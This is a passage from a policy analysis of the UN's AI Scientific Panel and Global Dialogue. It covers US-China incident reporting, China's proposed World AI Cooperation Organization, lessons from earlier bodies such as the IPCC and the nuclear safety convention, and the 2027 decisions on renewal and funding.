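The channel helps the other 191 member states much less. When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government database, Australia was not a party to any arrangement between the United States and China. The United States could offer its allies similar alerts, but a country with little influence in Washington or Beijing would still depend on another government's goodwill. Such countries would benefit most from a universal forum.

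The bilateral talks could help the UN bodies most by producing the common definition of AI incidents that Bengio wants. Xinhua reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked the Council for systems to report and classify incidents quickly and accurately. If American and Chinese officials agreed on what counts as a serious incident, the chairs of the second Dialogue could offer that definition to everyone else. Many governments would probably accept it, because few other texts would have the support of both powers.

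The two governments could also give the Panel a short account of each incident after the danger has passed, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. The Panel would then depend less on companies' disclosures.

The announced terms of the US-China deal give the UN no role. The Center on International Cooperation describes the UN's processes, which are open to all states, as a place where the deal and the coalitions of like-minded states might eventually come together. MacCarthy and Schonander think the bilateral talks could include more countries over time, but they envisage a network of specialised officials that would stay out of regulation. For now, the talks and the UN bodies are likely to work separately, with little contact.

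### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. In July 2026, 29 countries, about 15 percent of the UN's membership, signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters are tentatively planned for Shanghai.

Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Fu told the Security Council that it was the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI and that China would welcome more members. In the same speech, he supported the UN as the main channel, so Beijing evidently sees no contradiction between the two.

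Xiao writes that some people in Washington disagree and see the organisation as China's response to the American-led Pax Silica. Pax Silica's non-binding declaration had 24 signatories by late June 2026.

Joining Pax Silica has not stopped governments from working at the UN. El Salvador joined at the Washington summit on 25 and 26 June, and less than two weeks later its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva. Costa Rica, which helped negotiate the resolution that created both UN bodies, joined at the same summit.

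The new organisation could easily complement the UN on capacity-building. The Panel and the Dialogue have too little money to build data centres or train large numbers of engineers. If China pays for this work through the Shanghai organisation, developing countries will gain, and the UN bodies can spend more time on evidence and incidents.

Competition is more likely over rules. Suppose the organisation adopted its own safety test for AI agents, and its members required that test for government purchases. A developer could then pass in Shanghai and fail under a method preferred by the UN or the European Union. The United States and China would each be unlikely to accept results from a body led by the other. Both might then find the UN more attractive as neutral ground, or the UN might be left to describe two systems it could not reconcile.

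Nothing the officials have said publicly about the organisation suggests that its members will examine each other's conduct. The organisation therefore gives China another place to cooperate, but not yet an alternative to UN review.

### What acceptance would look like

Neither government needs to endorse a new institution to show that it accepts some scrutiny. These acts would be more convincing than a friendly speech:

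- **Answering a question.** After a Panel brief, the government replies in writing about a named developer on its territory, or asks the company to do so.
- **Reporting bad news.** It describes a serious incident involving one of its own companies in a format that other countries also use.
- **Sharing test results.** It gives the Panel's members results that identify the model, with enough detail for them to check the method.
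- **Sending someone who can respond.** Its delegation to the May 2027 Dialogue includes an official with authority over AI safety who takes questions from other governments.
- **Accepting a written duty.** It votes for a text under which it must itself explain certain incidents, and does so when one occurs.

Sharing test results would be difficult for the United States. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on one, but only approved American users could use the other, the more capable Mythos 5. A foreign reviewer would therefore need Washington's permission, as Britain's testers did in September. The administration could more realistically start by staying in UN meetings that cover an American accident and correcting any facts it thinks others have wrong.

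China can voice support for a larger UN role without taking any of these steps. A critical Panel brief about DeepSeek or Moonshot would be a better test. Beijing could let the company respond and publish its own regulators' findings. If it instead dismissed the brief as political, its support for the UN as the main channel would look much less valuable.

The incident channel offers an easier test of whether the two governments will accept a larger role for the UN bodies. Once either has told the other about an accident, the most sensitive audience already has the information, so either could give the Dialogue a summary with the dangerous details removed. A government that tells its main rival but refuses to tell anyone else is probably objecting to UN scrutiny itself, not only protecting secrets.

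## What happened to earlier bodies that began with reports and meetings

Supporters of the Panel and the Dialogue expect small tasks to lead to larger ones, while critics expect more reports and speeches. Earlier international bodies offer some evidence for both views. Five are especially relevant: the climate panel (IPCC), a Cold War group of seismologists, the UN's talks on cybersecurity, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

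Proposals for AI institutions often take powerful bodies as their models. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, draw lessons from the IAEA, the IPCC, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the World Health Organization. All but the IPCC get their main powers from treaties, so they are poor guides to how a body without powers acquires them. Strong bodies can also lose power. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend the WTO's binding dispute settlement, but the WTO lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

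### The climate panel's method for counting emissions

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988 to assess the science of climate change. Like the Panel, it had no authority to examine what any country did. In the 1990s it also began writing instructions for counting greenhouse gases.

The basic method is a multiplication:

emissions = activity × emission factor

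If a country burns 10 million tonnes of coal, and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it reports 24 million tonnes of emissions. The IPCC's guidelines give standard emission factors for countries with few measurements of their own, and more demanding methods for countries with better data.

Governments then wrote these methods into treaties. Article 5 of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to use methods that the IPCC had accepted and the treaty's parties had agreed on. Article 13 of the 2015 Paris Agreement has a similar rule for all parties. The IPCC's scientific reputation helped, but the demand for common methods came from governments. They had promised in the 1992 climate convention to report their emissions, and nobody could have compared the reports if each country had counted differently.

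The IPCC still does not review anyone. Under the Kyoto Protocol, separate teams of experts examined each developed country's figures, and a compliance committee could act on what they found. In April 2008 the committee ruled that Greece's system for estimating emissions fell short and barred Greece from emissions trading until November. Treaty bodies still do this work. An agenda for one such body under the UN climate convention lists technical analysis of countries' reports and support to help developing countries prepare them (UNFCCC, 2025).

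Counting emissions accurately does not oblige a country to reduce them. The system has also lost a major emitter, the United States, which left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

The closest parallel for the Panel is the environmental footprint that Guterres wants AI companies to publish. There is no standard method for measuring it yet, but the Panel's members could compare existing methods in a thematic brief under their present mandate. Writing an official method would probably go beyond summarising research, and no treaty yet requires anyone to use one.

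### The seismologists who prepared for a test ban

On 19 September 1957 the United States carried out the first underground nuclear test that kept all its radioactive products below ground. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the test's seismic signals had been detectable up to 400 kilometres away. Scientists protested, and the estimate rose to 3,700 kilometres because a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion. The difference mattered because a ban on underground tests is hard to enforce if nobody can detect them from abroad. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history of the Group of Scientific Experts by one of its members, begins with this episode.

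Experts from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 and discussed a network of up to 170 monitoring posts to detect nuclear tests. Governments never built it. The Soviet Union estimated that inspectors would have to check 20 suspicious events a year, while the United States estimated 100. Scientists kept meeting occasionally, but after a session in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such meetings would never produce a result. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments.

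The group got its mandate on 22 July 1976 from the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. Its members were to specify the stations, communication links and data centres that a worldwide monitoring system would need. They had no authority to decide whether a country had tested a bomb. American experts attended the first session that August. The Soviet Union stayed away but joined within a year.

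Over the next two decades the members moved from designing a system to operating one:

- In **1984** seismic stations sent short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, mainly over the communication links of the world's weather services.
- In **1991** they also exchanged full recordings over faster links. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data.
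- From **January 1995** a prototype international centre in Arlington worked continuously. More than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff, and the centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events in five years.

The participants practised mainly on natural earthquakes, so a government could show that its stations worked, and learn how other countries analysed signals, without revealing anything about its weapons. By August 1986 the Soviet Union was itself proposing that countries exchange full recordings.

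States negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was by then the most developed of the four techniques planned for the treaty, largely because of the group's work. North and Stead report that the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna took over from the prototype on 20 February 2000.

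The group benefited from long mandates, the freedom to choose its own leaders, and the participation of both superpowers. National research institutes contributed much of its money and equipment. But the group could not make governments want a test ban, and its members worked on a monitoring system for almost 18 years before governments began negotiating the treaty.

They also could not bring the treaty into force. The CTBTO (2026), the treaty's preparatory organisation, still describes its task as preparing the verification system for entry into force. According to Woo and Hoell's *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*, concerns about verification were central when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The prototype centre in Virginia had by then been operating for more than four years. *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament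 research institute (UNIDIR), attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles. The monitoring network recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but inspectors cannot visit a suspected site until the treaty takes effect.

VERTIC, a London organisation that works on verification, planned consultations in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America on setting up a similar group for nuclear disarmament (VERTIC 2019).

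The network of AI safety institutes resembles the seismic group more than the Panel does. The institutes run joint tests and practise on models that anyone can download. But China is not in the network, whereas the seismic group included both Cold War rivals from its first year.

### Cybersecurity talks that became permanent

The UN has discussed the security of computer networks since 2004, first in six rounds of small expert groups and then in two working groups open to all states. These talks produced 11 voluntary norms, including one that a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure.

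The second working group met from 2021 to 2025. According to the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), governments had told it from the start to establish "regular institutional dialogue" on the subject, so the group was meant to design its own successor. Resolution 79/325 contains no such instruction for the Dialogue.

On 11 July 2025 the working group agreed by consensus to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly endorsed the plan in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Mechanism meets for two weeks a year, one for a plenary and one for two thematic groups. It works in five-year cycles that each end with a review conference.

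To get everyone's agreement, the working group's chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, cut the draft report from 45 pages to 28. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that the plan for thematic groups shrank from three to two, which removed a group on international law and disappointed African and Arab delegations. Governments also discussed a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms but left it for further discussion, according to Digital Watch. The checklist could have given a future reviewer something specific to check.

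Delegations had a practical reason to want a permanent body. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), an analysis from the European cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, says they kept spending time on what would replace the temporary group instead of on cybersecurity. But temporary groups also had deadlines that pushed governments to compromise, and a permanent body has to find another source of urgency.

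#### The first year

At its first meeting, on 30 and 31 March 2026, the Mechanism elected El Salvador as chair for two years. Russia, supported by Iran, insisted that the thematic groups decide everything by consensus, including their agendas and recommendations, according to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026). If consensus means unanimity, any government can block a decision.

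The first full plenary followed in New York from 20 to 24 July. Its chair, Egriselda López, had co-chaired the AI Dialogue in Geneva two weeks earlier. Delegations adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027 without objection, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). They disagreed about whether López could choose the diplomats who would lead the thematic groups. Some, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, wanted all member states to elect or approve them.

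The sharpest dispute was over which outside organisations could attend. Governments blocked 50 of the 92 that applied, and a single objection was enough, even without a stated reason. EU Cyber Direct writes that many of the excluded groups operate networks, respond to attacks or research them. López spoke to the objecting governments, but none changed its position.

These rules would be a serious problem for AI, where companies hold much of the evidence. The working group's report says the participation rules set no precedent for other UN processes, but a government that wants to keep a critic out of the Dialogue could still ask for similar rules.

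In July, several states also said that AI helps attackers find software flaws and write convincing messages, and some asked the Mechanism not to duplicate the UN's work on AI governance. The thematic groups were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, so nobody could yet tell whether they would move faster than the plenary.

#### How close it comes to consultation

The most promising element is a directory in which each participating government lists diplomats and technical staff whom other governments can contact after an incident. The UN held four days of exercises in March 2025 so officials could practise using it.

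If someone attacks a hospital's computers from servers in another country, the directory lets officials in the two countries find each other quickly and ask what happened. It does not oblige anyone to investigate or give a useful answer, but it provides the first part of a consultative function. EU Cyber Direct considers a working crisis tool one of the more realistic results of the Mechanism's first five years.

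The review conference will examine the Mechanism's methods, not whether states followed the 11 norms. After two decades of talks, the forum is permanent but has no power to review states. Governments still disagree about whether the existing norms are enough or binding rules are needed.

### Biological weapons: a treaty without verification

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. Article V commits the parties to consult one another about problems, and Article VI allows them to complain to the UN Security Council.

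Governments came close to adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1992 to 1993 a group of experts studied possible measures, and from 1995 another group negotiated a legally binding protocol. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the proposed checks would not expose cheaters and would endanger its defence research and companies' confidential information.

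Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began holding yearly meetings of experts and diplomats in 2003. In 2006 they agreed to create an Implementation Support Unit, which began with three staff. The unit organises meetings and handles the reports that states exchange about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but it has no authority to check them.

Two disputes show how consultation works without independent evidence. In 1997 Cuba accused an American aircraft of releasing a crop pest. The parties held a consultative meeting, and its officers reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was so technical. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The parties met again but did not agree. Russia then asked the Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it.

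That year the parties also created a working group on strengthening the treaty. Its seven subjects include compliance and verification, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Delegates had spent 50 working days on these subjects before the group met in August 2026, according to CBW Events (2026), which reports on the negotiations. They had hoped to finish in December 2025, but the session ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025).

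By late August they had agreed on most of the draft, including much of the section on verification. That section sets out what future discussions of verification might cover, but it does not provide for inspectors. The draft would set up two new mechanisms, one to follow developments in science and technology and one for international cooperation and assistance.

The cooperation mechanism reflects a bargain like the one developing countries want on AI. Article X of the treaty promises wide access to biology for peaceful purposes. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each state interprets this duty for itself without a protocol or supporting institution. Some governments will not accept stronger controls unless they also get more cooperation, so a dispute over one mechanism can hold up both.

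Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that the conference had broken a "21-year-old deadlock". He remained optimistic but warned that the whole process could implode if they failed to agree. Richard Guthrie, who writes CBW Events' reports, heard some delegates wonder whether the work might be better done under another treaty (*The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). The working group's last session was due to open on 7 December 2026, before a conference of all parties in 2027.

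This is the strongest counterexample to the hope that repeated meetings and a small staff will lead to review. The parties had both for almost two decades, along with a clear ban, and still have no way to check compliance.

### Nuclear safety: review without penalties

The Convention on Nuclear Safety differs from the other cases because review was part of the treaty from the start. Governments adopted it in 1994 in response to the Chernobyl accident, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Every three years the parties meet in Vienna to question one another about their reports on civilian nuclear power plants. The IAEA provides the secretariat.

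The treaty has no penalties for a poor result, and the debates about each country are confidential. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the treaty are to consult at one of their meetings, so the treaty covers consultation as well as review.

Of the treaty's 98 parties, 87 attended the tenth review meeting in April 2026, according to the French regulator's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (ASNR, 2026). In Switzerland's review, for example, the other parties recognised four areas of good performance and one challenge, which was keeping enough technical experts in the long term. The Swiss regulator, ENSI (2026), published both the praise and the challenge.

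The United States and China both take part. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepared its report with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, according to *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). China's vice minister for the environment led the country's delegation at its review on 17 April. GMT8 Press' *The Chinese national report received high praise from all parties* (2026) mentions only compliments, which suggests that a government can use a review as publicity.

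Both governments have therefore agreed to answer other countries' questions about a dangerous civilian technology, including questions about plants run by companies. This weakens the claim that they would never do the same for AI. But they agreed after a disaster that had spread radioactive material across borders, and each reports through a national regulator that already inspects the plants.

Attempts to make the treaty stricter have had less success. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment with firmer duties to limit radioactive releases. In 2015, governments could not agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

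Peer review also has little power in a war. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says that Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant prevents Ukrainian authorities from exercising effective control there. Other parties can criticise this at a review meeting, but they cannot use the treaty to return the plant to Ukraine.

### The five cases beside the UN's AI bodies

| Body | Must states undergo review? | Is there independent data? | Is there a secretariat? | Do the leading powers support it? | Function gained |
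|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Not by the IPCC, but under climate treaties | Partly, from fuel statistics and measurements of the air | Yes | Unevenly; the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice | Methods for treaty reporting |
| Group of Scientific Experts | No | Yes, from seismic stations in many countries | A scientific secretary and staff at national institutes | Yes for the technical work, less for the treaty | Design and trial of a monitoring system |
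| UN cybersecurity talks | No | No | Yes, UN staff | Yes for a permanent forum, but they disagree about binding rules | Permanence and a contact directory |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No, only a duty to consult | No | Yes, a very small one | The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001 | A support unit |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Yes | Little beyond each country's own report | Yes, the IAEA | Yes | Review was there from the start |
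| **The Panel** | No | Only what others publish | Yes, UN staff, partly with donors' money | China supports a UN role, but the United States voted against the members' appointment | Assessment of one incident |
| **The Dialogue** | No | No | Yes, UN staff | China supports a UN role, but the United States opposes global governance | None yet |

Most of these bodies have a secretariat, so having one does not explain why some gained more than others, though the secretariat's quality may still matter. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that UN agencies compete for work on AI as donations shrink, and that some lobby governments to strengthen their mandates. A secretariat with these incentives could push for growth that helps its agency more than it helps governments.

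An obligation on states seems more important. The parties to the nuclear safety convention review one another because they committed to doing so. The IPCC's methods gained legal force because climate treaties already required reports. The meetings on cybersecurity and biological weapons produced no comparable duty. Independent data helped the seismologists build a credible system, but governments had to negotiate a treaty before anyone had a duty to use it.

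Formally, the Dialogue most resembles the cybersecurity talks. It starts with less support than the Global Mechanism, on which the United States joined the consensus. The Panel's one advantage over the Mechanism is that it can publish a brief without any government's consent.

### Why five cases prove little

These cases are well-known bodies that left records, not a random sample, and a different choice would give a different impression. Including the UN's Centre on Transnational Corporations, for example, would support the critics. It began work in 1975 and helped prepare a code of conduct for multinational companies, but governments abandoned the code in 1992 and the centre closed soon afterwards. Including the Universal Periodic Review of human rights would support the optimists, since it began without a new treaty and has covered every UN member.

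The conditions in the table also tend to occur together, because governments that want a review are more likely to accept a duty, pay for staff and share data. If a body then succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the duty caused the success or whether the governments' desire for a review led to both. Comparing five cases on four conditions cannot separate these explanations.

We also can't know what would have happened without this earlier work. The test ban's negotiators might have designed a monitoring system without 20 years of preparation, though probably a worse one. Chernobyl might have led to a safety treaty even if governments had never cooperated on nuclear power before.

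These cases can disprove some strong claims, but they don't show how likely the Panel or the Dialogue is to become a standing review body. The cybersecurity talks show that a temporary UN discussion can become permanent, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows that continued meetings don't always produce verification.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

#### Speed

The IPCC can keep a method for counting emissions for years because a tonne of coal releases about as much carbon dioxide today as it did in 1990. A test for AI can become useless much sooner, as the rapid rise in scores the Panel reported in July suggests. A treaty that named a particular test could be out of date before it took effect. Governments would do better to agree on who may update the test than to write a specific one into the treaty.

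A review body for AI would also find it hard to work as slowly as the seismologists did. They held their first global trial eight years after they started, and the physics of explosions did not change in that time. The parties to the nuclear safety convention can meet every three years because a power plant stays in place for decades. An AI model on sale during one review meeting might be off the market by the next, so reviewers would have to examine how a company develops and tests models in general, not only one product.

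#### Private developers

The bans on nuclear tests and biological weapons mainly concern what governments do, and the 11 cyber norms also address states. With AI, a government may know little about a model until the company that built it decides to explain it. Any promise between two governments is then limited by their power to get answers from their own companies.

The nuclear safety treaty deals with this problem through national regulators, which license the plants and can shut them down. Few governments have a comparable regulator for advanced AI. A country without one could still submit a report for peer review, but the report would mostly repeat what companies had told the government. Peer review might therefore start among governments that can already demand information, such as European Union members.

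#### Secrecy

Stations in other countries can record the seismic waves from an underground explosion without permission, but training an AI model produces no signal that shows outsiders what the model can do. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, so the comparison with seismic monitoring is much stronger for released models than for internal ones.

Biological research is closer to AI in this respect. The same equipment can be used for medicine or weapons, companies guard valuable secrets, and a visitor may not be able to tell what a laboratory's work is for. But unlike people running a secret weapons programme, AI developers have a reason to disclose some information, because they want customers, who can ask for test results and incident reports before they buy.

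## The 2027 decisions on agreed text, renewal and money

Earlier international bodies mostly gained new functions when governments wrote those functions into a text. Governments can next do this for the Panel and the Dialogue in 2027. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, which meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, must seek agreement among governments on priorities for AI governance. In September governments review the Global Digital Compact and can decide whether the two bodies continue, and with what tasks. They also have to settle who pays, a question the founding resolution largely left to donors.

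### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

Published attendance figures for the first Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, range from the Global Network Initiative's 2,200 to the 4,200 that Co-Chair Rein Tammsaar gave in his closing speech. Tammsaar's figure counts people who registered, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts the number of participants at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries. This is probably the most useful number, because governments will have to agree on the text in 2027.

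According to Tanner and colleagues, the Co-Chairs had spent six months consulting governments and others and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta write that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent the largest share. Governments alone ranked capacity-building ahead of safety, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

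This difference will matter more in New York than it did in Geneva. Companies, scientists and campaigners can contribute ideas to the common understandings, but only governments have to agree on them. If governments follow their own ranking, they will put help with computing power and skills ahead of testing and incident reports.

In their summary of 8 September, the Co-Chairs listed four areas of emerging convergence, which UN ODET reproduces:

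- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity and do not only gain access.
- Gaps in connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and particularly the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
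- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

None of the four areas of convergence mentions testing, incidents or verification, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes. Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the session on that theme, opened it by recalling Guterres's call for common methods to verify frontier systems, according to UN Transcripts. Governments that want such methods in the 2027 text therefore cannot cite the areas of convergence as proof that others already agree.

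The Center on International Cooperation reports that the Co-Chairs also acknowledged differing views on what form AI governance institutions should take. It is therefore unclear whether governments want a stronger Dialogue, a new organisation or better use of existing institutions.

Tammsaar was more ambitious in his closing speech. He said the world lacks practical mechanisms, not principles, and relayed a challenge to arrive in New York with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, made a similar request in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), calling for governments to carry out multilateral commitments, with financing and measurable progress. A reviewer could assess whether commitments of this kind were met.

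The programme left little time to develop any. In January, Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements. On the second afternoon in Geneva, ministers were still working through a list of speakers from the day before. The closing session ran late, and staff asked everyone to leave quickly because the room was needed for another event. Co-Chair Egriselda López said she hoped there would be more time to hear every speaker.

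The Global Network Initiative reports that people outside government also had a complaint. At a meeting held just after the Dialogue, participants from civil society, academia, industry and international organisations said that multilateral AI governance had created platforms for exchange but had not shown how their input shaped the results. The new Co-Chairs could address this with little effort by publishing a list of the main proposals they receive and what they did with each.

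In Geneva the Dialogue also received its first report from another part of the UN. In December 2025, in a resolution on digital development, the Assembly had asked the UN's inter-agency working group on AI to map the system's capacity-building programmes, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. Officials presented the results on 7 July. They had found 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, but only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one entity. The Assembly had thus given the Dialogue something to examine without reopening resolution 79/325. Capacity-building is an uncontroversial subject, but the same method could be useful for harder ones.

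### The Panel's first exchange with the Assembly

The Panel held its first exchange with the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, and there was no sign of a second by early December.

About 35 delegations spoke in less than three hours, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States was not among them. Groups of countries had five minutes each and individual countries three, with an automatic cut-off. Algeria's delegate lost the microphone while asking the Co-Chairs questions.

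Developing countries disagreed about whether the Panel should give advice. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the July report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations" and what the Panel would propose on financing and technology transfer. China also hoped for practical recommendations. India, also a member of the Group of 77, urged the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid "policy prescription". Bengio replied that the Panel does not make recommendations, and Ressa told delegates that policy was their job.

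The European Union and Britain asked how the Panel would, without exceeding its mandate, tell governments that its evidence clearly called for action. Bengio said that members had kept this limit in mind throughout their work, but he did not explain how they would handle such a case. The Panel faced such a case three months later, when it wrote about OpenAI's agents, and resolved it by describing safeguards as options.

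Several African and Asian delegations came close to asking for review. Uganda said developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. Nepal said it inherits systems "without international mechanisms to assess their standards". Kenya wanted independent oversight and systems that outsiders can audit. These governments also asked for access and training, but their statements show that developing countries care about safety too.

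Other requests were about what the Panel should cover. The EU suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including cybersecurity, children and the labour market. The United Arab Emirates asked whether the July report would deal with people with disabilities, and offered its support in "exploring follow-up action" (UAE Mission to the UN, 2026). South Korea, whose ambassador now co-chairs the Dialogue, wanted the Panel's view on what existing governance efforts achieve and what role the Dialogue should play.

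No delegation asked about the conduct of a named company or government. But the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, invited delegations to submit further questions in writing and said the Panel would report back after Geneva. A consultative function would need the same practice. If the Panel publishes each question with its reply, governments will have a small example of a routine they might later apply to one another.

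### An agreed text in place of a summary

Paragraph 8 of the resolution requires the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, besides writing a summary, to consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". Their predecessors did not have this task.

| | Co-Chairs' summary | Common understandings |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what goes in? | The two Co-Chairs | Governments, in consultations that the Co-Chairs lead |
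| Whose views does it cover? | Everyone who took part | Governments, taking others' contributions into account |
| Can one government remove a sentence? | No | Probably, if the Co-Chairs insist on consensus |
| What is it for? | A record that later Co-Chairs can use | An input to the Compact review and to further discussions |

For example, the Co-Chairs might write in a summary that several speakers had asked for compatible incident reports, but nobody could hold a government to that. In a common understanding, governments might agree to define a serious AI incident by the end of 2028. This would not be legally binding either, but in 2029 other governments could ask what had happened to the definition.

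The resolution does not define "common understandings", set a length, explain what happens if governments fail to agree, or require unanimity. But UN negotiators usually seek consensus, and a text on priorities would lose much of its value if the governments with the largest AI industries rejected it. The safest draft would repeat the four areas of convergence. A more useful one would add two or three points that governments could later check, even if the rest stayed general.

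The Co-Chairs have little time for a task this large. They were appointed on 16 October, 199 days before the second Dialogue opens. Tammsaar said his team worked for 249 days on the first Dialogue, which did not have to produce an agreement among governments. But paragraph 8 does not require the Co-Chairs to finish by the Dialogue. If governments are close to agreement in May, the Co-Chairs can keep consulting until the review in September.

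They will also work with a different Secretary-General, because Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. Participants in the July policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised named the change of UN leadership as one reason the way forward was unclear. In Geneva, Guterres proposed common baselines for frontier systems. His successor could take up his proposals, but the Co-Chairs cannot plan on it.

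De Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's November analysis that this work will set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes beyond its current mandate. That is plausible, because governments that agree on even a short text will find it easier to ask the third pair of Co-Chairs for another. If they argue for six months and produce nothing, opponents of a larger role will have a good example to cite.

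### If the Assembly decides nothing about renewal

The Assembly, not the common understandings, decides whether to renew either body. Under paragraph 12, it "may" consider and decide on the continuation of both sets of terms of reference during the Compact review. The resolution assigns that review to the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues place it in May, alongside the second Dialogue.

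The resolution does not state what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. Some participants in the July discussion thought the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, while the Panel has three years. Parts of the text support this reading. Governments chose a setting only for the 2026 and 2027 meetings and gave a special task only to the second pair of Co-Chairs. The reference to "continuation" also implies that something would otherwise end. If both bodies carried on automatically, paragraph 12 would add little, since the Assembly can change its own resolutions at any time.

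Other parts of the resolution suggest that the Dialogue continues every year until the Assembly stops it. In paragraph 5, governments decided to convene it "annually", alternating between Geneva and New York, and set no end date. Under paragraph 6, it will "initially" take place at the two listed meetings. Paragraph 7 provides for two Co-Chairs for "each Dialogue". The United Nations' official page also describes the Dialogue as yearly.

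The Panel's timetable also suggests that the Dialogue is meant to continue after May 2027. The Panel's members serve until February 2029 and must write a report for governments every year and present it at the Dialogue. If the Dialogue ended in May 2027, they would have to write a report in 2028 with no Dialogue at which to present it. The drafters may, however, have overlooked this.

The case for automatic continuation is stronger on the wording alone, but a meeting also needs a room, staff and two Co-Chairs. If the review ends without a decision and the Assembly's president wants to appoint Co-Chairs for a 2028 meeting in Geneva, a government that opposes the Dialogue could object that the Dialogue's mandate has run out. UN managers who are short of staff could then decline to assign anyone until the Assembly clarifies the matter, and the Dialogue could end without any government voting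 to end it.

The Panel's future is more secure, but only until its members' terms expire. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to hold an open call for candidates and recommend 40 people, but it does not mention a later call. Governments could remove both doubts by deciding in one sentence that the Dialogue will continue to meet each year and that the Secretary-General will hold a new call before each Panel's term ends.

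### Staff and money

The Assembly added no money to the UN's budget when it created the two bodies, and the UN must support them within existing resources. Officials have to fit the work around their other duties, or agencies have to lend staff.

Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, coordinated a joint secretariat for the first Dialogue, with help from ODET and the Secretary-General's office. Diplomats from Estonia and El Salvador, whose missions López described as quite small, did much of the remaining work. This arrangement worked once, thanks to long hours and goodwill. It would not suit a body that had to receive complaints all year, because diplomats change posts and their governments change priorities.

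Even with its four donors, the Panel lacks secure funding for basic needs. In June Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel's retreat in Madrid had been vital to finishing the report on time, and he asked delegations to help pay for more such meetings. The members live on five continents and mostly worked online, but he thought meeting in person had set the tone for the drafting.

The UN's cash shortage makes the rule on existing resources more restrictive. Many members pay their dues late or not in full, and in January 2026 Guterres warned them that the organisation could run out of money. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the meeting that appointed the Panel also took note of arrears under Article 19 of the UN Charter. Under that article, a member can lose its vote if it owes as much as its dues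 for the previous two years.

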